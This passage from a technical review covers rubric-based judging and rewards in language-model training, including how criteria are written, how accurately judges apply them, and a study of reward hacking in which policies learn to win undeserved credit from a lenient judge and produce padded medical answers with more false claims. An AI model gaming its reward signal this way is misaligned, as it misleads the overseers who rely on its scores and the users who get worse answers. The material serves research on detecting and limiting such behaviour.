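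The generic list that did badly in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments shows why self-contained criteria matter. Its four criteria were that the answer contains correct information, covers all the essential parts of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. A judge must already know the right dose to apply the first criterion to the bicarbonate question, but a criterion that names 150 mEq supplies it. *QUBRIC* (2026) rules out abstract criteria for this reason in its rubric-writing prompt, which requires each criterion to include every detail the grader needs.

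The generic list also missed each prompt's particular requirements, but that may not be the only reason it failed. Its four equally weighted yes/no criteria allow only five different rewards, so answers in a group probably tie more often than they would under seven or eight criteria with different weights. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Where criteria come from

Chen and colleagues sort criteria by whether they rest on the task, on how models behave, or on outside knowledge. Criteria based on the task start with the instruction, which often implies more than it states. Human annotators for RubricBench, a test of rubric-based judging, wrote their criteria from the instruction alone. For a walking tour for elderly visitors, they could infer that the route needs rest breaks and easy access. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that when a language model writes the criteria,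 it may just repeat the instruction as a series of questions. An instruction also can't show which mistakes models tend to make.

Viswanathan and colleagues had four Qwen models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, answer each instruction. A larger model then read these answers, which varied in quality, and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. The researchers compared these checklists with ones written from the instruction alone. They rated the checklists for the first 50 instructions of a benchmark's easy set by hand, and had GPT-4o rate those for all 500 instructions in the benchmark.

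| Quality of the checklist | By hand, instruction only | By hand, after seeing answers | GPT-4o, instruction only | GPT-4o, after seeing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| One aspect per item | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Follows naturally from the instruction | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Preferred overall (%) | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

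The two sets of ratings point in opposite directions on comprehensiveness, although Viswanathan and colleagues describe them as consistent in direction. The checklists written after seeing answers scored 8 points higher than the others in the hand ratings and 4.4 points lower in GPT-4o's. The samples differ, and 50 instructions is a small number. Training with the checklists written after seeing answers gave better results on FollowBench and IFEval, but no difference on InFoBench (84.1 against 84.3). It isn't clear that wider coverage was the reason for the gains. In both sets of ratings, these checklists were more objective and kept better to one aspect per item, and either could have helped. Viswanathan and colleagues also suggest that a policy already trained to follow instructions has little to learn from a list that restates them.

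A reference answer can supply facts missing from both the instruction and a set of flawed answers. In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiments, basing the rubric on a reference answer added about 4 points. Changing the model that wrote the rubrics made less difference. Without a reference answer, scores ranged from 31.1 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 34.2 with GPT-4o, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better than the 32-billion one.

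How much a reference answer contributes to a rubric depends on its content. The reference answer to the "immulcifier" question is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. It accounts for one of the seven criteria, so the other six must have come from the question or from the model that wrote the rubric. But a detailed reference answer may lead to a rubric that gives full marks to only one acceptable approach and not to others.

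Experts know which errors do harm, and they can write the criteria themselves. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe expert rubrics as precise but sometimes narrow in coverage, and model-written rubrics as easy to produce in bulk but often generic.

Criteria can also come from comparing a better answer with a worse one. In *QUBRIC*, the better answer comes from a teacher model and the worse one from the policy. The critical criteria cover the user's explicit constraints, the content that both answers share, and whatever the better answer does well that the worse one lacks. This is a good way to find requirements that the policy misses. However, two answers usually differ in many ways, and a single pair doesn't show which difference made one better. If the teacher also writes longer answers, some of its extra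 detail may become critical criteria.

Criteria drawn from current models' answers may also become less useful as models improve. A checklist based on a 7-billion-parameter model's mistakes may not cover the mistakes of a much better one. *Rubricon* (2026) points out that much of the existing research hasn't tested how well a model's rubrics score the answers of future, stronger models.

### Does a rubric make a judge more accurate?

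Gunjal and colleagues tested judges on 3,027 HealthBench prompts with physician-approved answers. The o3 model made a worse version of each answer, for example by removing a safety warning or adding a subtle medical error, and people checked that it was worse. A judge was right if it scored the original higher. With a rubric, judges of every size were right more often, and the smaller ones improved the most. Rubrics written without a reference answer also helped, but less.

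This test favoured rubrics. The reference answers appear to be the same physician-approved answers that the judge was supposed to prefer. If so, the rubric listed what the right answer contained, and the judge only had to identify which version had lost some of it.

Checklists did worse on RewardBench, whose answer pairs come from elsewhere. Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist scores trailed Skywork on safety (71.4% against 93.0%) and reasoning (88.5% against 98.1%). On difficult chat questions, their 80.7% beat ArmoRM's 76.8% but not Skywork's 89.9%. For this test, the model wrote its checklists from the instruction alone, without seeing any answers, so the comparison doesn't cover the better kind of checklist that Viswanathan and colleagues used in training. Working from the instruction alone seems especially risky for safety, because a list of what a harmful request asks for will favour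 the answer that provides it, unless the list also requires a refusal.

Shen and colleagues at Meta found that a judge can be less accurate with a rubric than without one. They used 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to difficult JudgeBench questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and 10,200 pairs of chat answers that people had compared, from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The judge also wrote the rubrics.

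| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Recursive decomposition, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

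Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered GPT-4o's JudgeBench score by almost 13 points and Llama's by almost 16. Using sample answers as well to write the rubrics eliminated most of this loss, but it produced a real gain in only one of the four columns.

Two of the scores in the second row are well below the 50% that guessing would give. Shen and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria that distract the judge. Ties may also contribute, since their judge prefers an answer only if its total is higher, and two competent answers can easily meet every criterion on a broad list. In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report that more than a quarter of the pairs on two benchmarks tied when their own rubric judge gave yes/no verdicts.

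Jiang and colleagues also compared two ways for a judge to use a rubric. GPT-4.1-Mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged the answers. Average accuracy over ten tests was 64.9% without a rubric, 71.3% when the judge used a rubric to compare two answers side by side, and 42.1% when it used a rubric to score each answer separately. GRPO needs separate scores, so a rubric that looks helpful in side-by-side tests may do much worse as a reward. But for Qwen-3-8B the difference was small, with 57.3% for separate scoring and 58.9% for side-by-side comparison.

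### Splitting criteria until they tell answers apart

Recursive decomposition, the method in the last two rows of Shen and colleagues' table, attacks broad criteria directly. A language model first writes a rubric after reading the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The procedure then repeats three operations:

1. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
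2. A filter discards any new criterion that favours an answer from the small Llama3-8B over one from GPT-4o, on the assumption that GPT-4o's answer is better.
3. Another filter discards criteria that largely repeat existing ones.

The loop stops once the filters have rejected more than 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the process expanded the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The filter in step 2 is rough, because a small model can sometimes do better on a particular point, such as brevity, and the filter would then remove a good criterion.

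Shen and colleagues justify the procedure with an upper bound on the chance that the weighted total picks the wrong answer. The bound falls as this ratio rises:

$$\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better answer, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the criteria's errors vary, separately and together. Two equally useful criteria with independent errors give twice the ratio of one. If their errors always coincide, the second criterion adds nothing, but a plain sum would still count the same information twice. Estimating $\mu$ takes labelled data, which Shen and colleagues don't have, so they estimate only $\Sigma$ and use it to reduce the influence of overlapping criteria. This raised GPT-4o's JudgeBench accuracy by 3.3 points over equal weights.

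The choice of sample answers mattered more than the weights. GPT-4o reached 73.3% with samples from both models and 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone, but only 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. Without Gemini's answers, its gain over using no rubric fell from 17.7 points to 6.7. Shen and colleagues attribute this to seeing a different style of reasoning. But JudgeBench questions mostly depend on whether an answer is correct, and a rubric based on another model's solutions can pass on that model's knowledge. Much of the improvement may therefore have the same source as the gain from reference answers in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments.

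### Human criteria against the judge's own

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's own criteria with human ones while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The benchmark has 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, and in many of them the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Two annotators wrote yes/no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most lists had four to six items.

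All seven judges scored higher with a rubric they had written themselves than with none, by 1.6 to 19 points, and human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. GPT-5.1 scored 51.5% without a rubric, 54.6% with its own and 82.9% with the human one. This seems to contradict Shen and colleagues' finding that rubrics written from the instruction do harm, since these judges also wrote theirs from the instruction. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs whose surface features mislead a judge. Two of their judges scored about 40% without a rubric, so almost any list that drew attention to the content could help.

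Writing more criteria did not close the gap with human rubrics. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% when it sampled four rubrics and 46.8% when it sampled 32. Gemini-3-Flash scored 58.0% with its own full rubric, but 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from the human list. The human annotators had evidently identified conditions that the models missed, and none of the five automatic methods that Zhang and colleagues examined recovered much more than half of them.

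The gap was widest on safety. DeepSeek-v3.2 got 33.8% of the safety pairs right without a rubric and between 31.3% and 38.8% with rubrics it wrote itself, depending on the method. With human rubrics, which stated when an answer should refuse, it got 95.0% right. There were only about 80 safety pairs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge rarely came up with a rule about refusing, though it could apply one it was given.

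### Learning criteria from people's choices

Preference labels don't include reasons, but *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes a way to infer possible ones. A language model is given a prompt with the chosen and rejected answers and writes two kinds of criteria: "hard rules", which state constraints in the prompt, and "principles", which describe more general qualities of a strong answer. *Rubricon* reports that only examples consistent with the human preference are then kept in the training data. Fine-tuning on these examples produces a rubric writer and a judge, together called Rubric-RM, which outperformed other reward models by 8.4% across eight benchmarks.

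Jiang and colleagues train the rubric writer and the judge in turn, starting both from Qwen-3-8B. They begin with a short round of supervised training on OpenRubrics data, with verdicts from GPT-5-mini, and after that use only human preferences as labels.

While the judge trains, the rubric writer stays fixed. The judge scores both answers in a pair several times. It earns a reward each time it scores the preferred answer above the rejected answer's average, or the rejected answer below the preferred answer's average. Then the judge stays fixed while the rubric writer trains. The writer proposes several rubrics for the same prompt, and each earns a reward if the judge scores the preferred answer higher when using it. Long or repetitive rubrics earn less. The writer isn't given the answers, so it has to learn which criteria tend to separate good answers from bad ones for a given kind of instruction.

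To reduce ties, Jiang and colleagues replace each yes/no verdict with the probability the judge gives to "true" minus the probability it gives to "false". On InFoBench, this settled 98 of 140 ties correctly, compared with 63 using random probabilities. On IFBench, it settled 68 of 115 correctly, about the same as the 67 settled using random probabilities. Unlike random probabilities, the judge's probabilities left most of the already correct verdicts unchanged on both benchmarks.

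The finished system averaged 73.1% accuracy over ten tests, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM and 57.3% for Qwen-3-8B when Jiang and colleagues only prompted it to write and apply rubrics. Most of the improvement over prompting came from the supervised round, which had already raised accuracy to 69.3%. Preference data can therefore teach a model to write useful criteria from the instruction alone, although this system also used GPT-5-mini.

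A rubric writer trained this way can learn people's bad reasons for preferring an answer along with their good ones. It is rewarded for agreeing with the label, so if people in the data often chose the longer answer, criteria that favour extra detail will earn it more reward. A reward model can learn the same bias, but a rubric writer states it as a criterion that a developer can read and delete.

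### When a list narrows the judge's view

A list helps a judge most when it contains information the judge would otherwise lack, such as a dose from a physician's answer, a solution from a stronger model or a condition that a careful annotator noticed. A judge that writes its own criteria from the prompt has no such source. Its list can still make it give less weight to length and formatting, as it probably did on RubricBench, but the judge may then also give less weight to anything the list omits.

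In one RubricBench example, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years and gave no interest rate. The human criteria required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. Under the model-written criteria, which checked the arithmetic, an answer that assumed 3% and calculated a total passed, while one that asked for the rate failed because it contained no number.

A judge can notice a problem in an answer and still have to score it by the listed criteria. Jiang and colleagues describe a question about the difference between birding and bird watching. A competing system wrote criteria for it about conciseness, organisation, neutral tone and whether the answer made a direct comparison. The system's judge flagged one of the two answers as factually inaccurate, but that answer met most of the criteria and won.

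## When the judge misapplies a criterion

An answer can earn more reward than it deserves because the judge credits it with a criterion it doesn't meet, or because it meets the criteria but is poor in ways the rubric doesn't cover. A more accurate judge would correct only the first problem. That problem is also easier to measure, since a better judge can check the same answer against the same criterion.

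### How often judges get a criterion wrong

*RubricEval* (2026) tests judges on 3,486 verdicts about single criteria from instruction-following tasks. GPT-4o, a widely used judge for such tasks, scored 55.97% on the harder subset. Judges did better when they considered one criterion at a time instead of a whole checklist, and when they wrote out their reasoning.

Newer models do much better, at least on clearly worded criteria. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 human verdicts on whether a long research report or the record of a coding agent's work met a given criterion. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so a judge that marks every criterion as met gets 50%. On the research reports, the best judge scored 94.7% and human annotators scored 94.5%.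 On the coding records, which are about seven times as long, the best judge scored 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that many developers can afford to run, scored 88.9% on the reports and 77.1% on the coding records. Peng and colleagues first removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to check, so judges would probably make more errors on an unfiltered rubric.

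In the mistakes examined, some frontier judges accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion. Others added requirements that the criterion didn't contain, such as a particular wording.

### Why the pattern of errors matters

Suppose a judge credits an unmet criterion with probability $a$ and rejects a met one with probability $b$, whatever else the answer contains. Its expected verdict is

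$$\mathbb{E}[\text{verdict}] = a + (1 - a - b)\,m$$

where $m$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, use this model for rewards that mark a whole answer right or wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes $a$, so random errors only shrink the signal by the factor $1 - a - b$.

The same reasoning applies to each criterion in a rubric. If the judge credits an unmet criterion 20% of the time and rejects a met one 10% of the time, the factor is 0.7, and a criterion with a weight of 10 influences training roughly as much as one with a weight of 7 would under a perfect judge. Random errors therefore slow learning and reduce the influence of the criteria that are hardest to judge.

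The model fails when $a$ depends on how the answer is written. A policy can then raise its reward by moving towards answers that the judge wrongly credits, while $m$ stays at 0. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such errors can make training stall or collapse even when they are rare at first, and that a judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy during training. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used a simple task with deliberately introduced errors and likewise found that a checker's overall error rate did not predict which of these outcomes followed. It left rubric rewards for later work.

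### One policy, two judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this directly with rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, using prompt-specific rubrics from the RubricHub collection. For each subject, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other training settings the same across the four runs. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to reward and to grade their policies, so its mistakes matter for their results too.

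A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the policy's answers at regular checkpoints, but its verdicts were never used in the reward. The panel used the same rubrics, grading instructions and formula as the training judge, so if the training judge's score rises while the panel's doesn't, the difference must come from their verdicts.

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each candidate judge's verdicts with the panel's majority vote on answers to 1,000 prompts per subject. The table gives percentages of all verdicts.

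| Training judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

Both judges give undeserved credit more often than they withhold deserved credit. For GPT-4o-mini on science, the ratio is more than four to one. Another candidate, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did worse, agreeing with the panel on only 61.9% of the medical verdicts and wrongly giving credit in 37.1%.

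### The exploitation rate

A policy's reward normally rises through a mixture of real improvement and undeserved credit. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this newly credited weight that all three panel members reject:

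$$\text{Exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{c \,\in\, \text{New} \,\cap\, \text{Rejected}} w_c}{\sum_{c \,\in\, \text{New}} w_c}$$

Here $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. "New" is the set of criteria, across all test prompts, that the judge newly credits at this checkpoint, and "Rejected" is the set that the whole panel rejects.

The bicarbonate rubric from Gunjal and colleagues' experiments can serve as an example, with invented verdicts.

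| Criterion | Weight | Judge, previous checkpoint | Judge, now | Panel members who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard formula | 5 | Met | Met | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Met | Met | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 3 | Not met | Met | 1 |

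The last three criteria are newly credited and are worth 12 points in total. The panel unanimously rejects only the credit for the 4-point explanation, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. The undeserved credit for using the patient's weight and blood values doesn't count because it isn't new, and the credit for the step-by-step calculation doesn't count because one panel member accepts it. Under a majority vote, the rate would be 7/12, or 58%.

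Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the rate over 300 test prompts per subject. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, without an upward trend. When they repeated the medical training under GPT-4o-mini with larger policies, Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

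The exploitation rate can start at 39% even though the judge wrongly credits only 10.3% of criteria, because the rate covers only verdicts that change from "not met" to "met" between two checkpoints. Borderline criteria, where the judge is least reliable, probably change most often. The 10.3% is a share of all verdicts, most of which don't change.

Part of the rise may also come from real progress slowing. When fewer of the newly credited criteria are real gains, mistakes make up a larger share of them, even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. The scores are better evidence that undeserved credit accumulated. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the training judge's score kept rising to the end, while the panel's score levelled off and then fell slightly.

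HealthBench showed a similar decline, with GPT-4.1 grading answers to 1,000 of its prompts.

| Training step | Panel score, trained with GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, trained with GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
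| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The choice of judge made no difference at step 50. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then fell slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the policy lost 25% of its gain by step 450, but the loss calculated from their scores is 19% (0.015 of a 0.078 gain). The policy still finished well above its starting point, though about 4 points out of 100 below the policy trained with the stronger judge.

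### Three kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases in which the panel unanimously rejected a newly credited criterion. GPT-5.4 used the explanations from both sides to describe each failure in a sentence that left out the subject matter. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into categories.

One medical criterion in their data requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red-cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The invented answers below show how a judge could wrongly mark this criterion as met in each of the three ways.

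| Mistake | Share of cases | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Plasma volume rises more than red-cell mass (nothing about dilution) |
| Treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | A slightly low blood count is normal in pregnancy (the judge fills in the reason) |
| Matches the topic too loosely | 29.4% | The amount of blood in the body changes during pregnancy |

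Most mistakes of the first kind involved a criterion with two requirements, only one of which the answer met. These made up 32.9% of all cases, while answers that listed too few items made up only about 3%. In about half the cases of implied content, the answer lacked the required claim. In the rest, it made the main claim but left out a reason, contrast or qualifier that the criterion also required. These cases are hard to distinguish from those where the answer met half of a compound requirement, so the exact shares depend on how the sorting model classified them. Loose matches were mostly answers on the right general topic, but some named a related concept instead of the required one.

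GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both models and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude from this that the mistakes reflect basic limits of checking rubrics with a model. The similar proportions are less surprising than they seem, because the categories are broad and the sample contains only undeserved credit. The sample therefore could not include the opposite mistake, in which the judge adds requirements that the criterion doesn't contain. Better support for Mahmoud and colleagues' conclusion comes from Peng and colleagues, who found the same acceptance of partial evidence in other models and on other tasks.

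Stricter instructions did not reliably improve the judges' scores. The grading instructions in these experiments already required an answer to meet every part of a criterion before the judge returned "true". Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that required explicit and complete satisfaction. On the coding records, it raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 8.5 points but lowered that of Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge, by 9.2. On the research reports, it lowered both. Taking a majority of three to five verdicts from the same judge helped somewhat, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

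Judging several criteria in one call may also have contributed to the undeserved credit, since both the training judges and the panel read the whole rubric at once. In Peng and colleagues' tests, every judge did worse on the coding records when a call contained four or five criteria, though the effect on research reports was small and mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judging each criterion separately changed agreement by less than 1.5 points on a set of medical answers with human labels. For answers of ordinary length, separate calls would therefore probably not have prevented much of the undeserved credit. Splitting compound criteria might help more, since joined requirements account for a third of the cases, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

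### How far to trust the panel

These exploitation rates depend on the panel being right when it overrules the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this against about 3,200 verdicts from medical experts and as many from science experts, using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
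| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

By this measure, GPT-OSS-120B is as good as the panel used to check it. The human labels therefore give little reason to favor the panel when the two disagree, and some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may have been deserved. The finding about GPT-4o-mini is better supported because that model also trails the panel on human labels, though the gap of 4 to 6 points is much smaller than its agreement with the panel suggests. The experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models to different prompts, so the check covers the panel's general competence but not its verdicts on these policies' answers.

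Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because one dissenting panel member is enough to keep a credit from being counted as exploitation. The rates are lower bounds only if the three models don't share mistakes, and model judges often do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used human labels from seven benchmarks, including HealthBench, to compare three inexpensive language-model judges with two classifiers that return a probability for each permitted verdict. On the classifiers' most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time for one classifier and 86.5% for the other. Independent errors would have matched about half the time.

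Peng and colleagues report more encouraging results for a panel of models from several companies. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. Chance alone would have produced less overlap, though, because each model got only about 5% to 15% of criteria wrong. Requiring all three models to agree should remove many individual mistakes, but it will leave the ones they share.

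Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy per setting because of the cost, so their confidence intervals measure variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The medical result under GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to be due to chance, because all three policy sizes showed a similar climb. But small differences, such as a HealthBench decline of 1.5 points, could come from one unlucky run.

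### Cheap judges that worked

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial rubrics with up to 12 judges, then had three frontier models grade the trained policies. The 8-billion-parameter policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight judge, scored on average one point out of 100 below the best policy in each comparison. Grading with Gemma cost 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models. They chose Gemma after seeing these results, so the figures make it look slightly better than it is.

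This is compatible with what happened with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, because a cheap judge is not necessarily weak, and GPT-4o-mini is comparatively old. Very weak judges did harm training. Policies trained with LFM2 24B, which agreed least with the frontier models, scored poorly, and the smallest of them fell well below its starting score.

However, agreement alone did not predict which judges would be good for training. On the harder HealthBench prompts, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models about equally well (an F1 of 0.76). The policy trained with Gemma was one of the best, while the one trained with Qwen3 8B ended below its starting score. This could happen if some judges' errors are easier for a policy to trigger than others', but Plesner and colleagues didn't test for such errors or run controlled repeats with different random seeds, so the cause is unknown. A developer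 choosing a judge would learn more from checking its verdicts on the policy's own answers during training than from an agreement score measured beforehand.

### A stopping signal without an outside judge

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubric. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view. The policy then calculates how probable each of these answers is with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

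$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If it is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. If training raises the no-rubric value to −0.6, the gap shrinks to −0.1 and the ratio rises to about 90%. A gap close to zero means the policy's ordinary answers have come to resemble those it writes when it can see the criteria.

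Those rubric-guided answers are hard to match. The panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 on the medical prompts when the policy could see the rubric. Without seeing the rubric, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored about half that at best.

In all four main runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped closing and the panel's score stopped improving midway through training, but a developer watching only the training judge's score would have had no reason to stop. The gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's best score in every run. Across the three policy sizes trained on medical prompts, stopping at the gap's best value would have lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's highest score. The benefit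 is modest because the policies had declined only slightly by the end of training. A developer can also recognise the peak only after training has passed it.

The gap can't show what the rubric omits, because it also closes when a policy fully learns an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept narrowing until near the end of training, but frontier judges that did not see the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model's answers.

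## What a list of criteria leaves out

Accurate verdicts on every criterion do not guarantee good answers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two training judges, which made comparatively few mistakes. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the final policy's answers to 500 medical prompts with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they could not.

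Both ways of judging produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of them, the judges with the rubric chose the trained policy and the judges without it chose the untrained model. The opposite split occurred on eight. The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
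| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each of the three models scored the trained policies higher on completeness but lower on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. The drop in overall quality was smaller with the stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, than with GPT-4o-mini. It was about 1 point rather than 2.3 in medicine, and about 0.3 points rather than 1.7 in science. But none of the four trained policies matched the untrained model, and the closest won only 37.6% of its comparisons.

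### What the rubric-free judges looked for

These judges did not see the prompt's own rubric, but their instructions listed the first five qualities in the table and asked for a score on each before the overall mark. Padding lowers the scores for both conciseness and relevance. The instructions also asked the judges to score a response that lists many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The trained policy's answers differed from the untrained model's in roughly this way, so some of the reversal may come from the instructions.

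The scale for factual correctness counts errors, giving a 5 for one or two wrong claims and a 1 for five or more. A longer answer therefore scores lower even if the same share of its claims is wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the answers to 200 prompts through eight checkpoints, comparing only answers to the same prompt. As an answer met more of its rubric, it made more claims (a correlation of 0.42) and more false claims (0.18), but the share of false claims hardly changed (−0.03). The policy probably didn't become less reliable per claim, but a patient reading one of its answers would see more false statements.

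The panel was compared with experts only on single criteria, and nobody checked the overall preferences against people. Judges without a rubric did poorly on the difficult pairs in *RubricBench*, which is some reason for caution. But the worse answer in those pairs was often the longer one, whereas here the longer answers lost, so a bias toward long answers can't explain the reversal. An excessive bias against long answers could explain it, and Fein and colleagues found one in several newer reward models.

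The answers seem to have become more padded and to have contained more false claims while the rubric score rose. Whether they became worse overall depends on how much a reader values completeness. A blind comparison of whole answers by physicians would test this better than a fourth model judge.

### Criteria for including and criteria for avoiding

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics themselves encouraged this kind of answer. They used a language model to classify all 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt, by what the judge has to check. Criteria for including something (presence criteria) carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for avoiding something (absence criteria) carried 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% fit neither group.

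| What the criterion checks | Share of weight (%) | Met by untrained model (%) | Met by trained policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific claim | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Lists certain items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Follows a style or format | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2** | **27.6** | **42.5** |
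| Avoids a particular fault | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| Contains no false statements | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6** | **51.6** | **49.6** |

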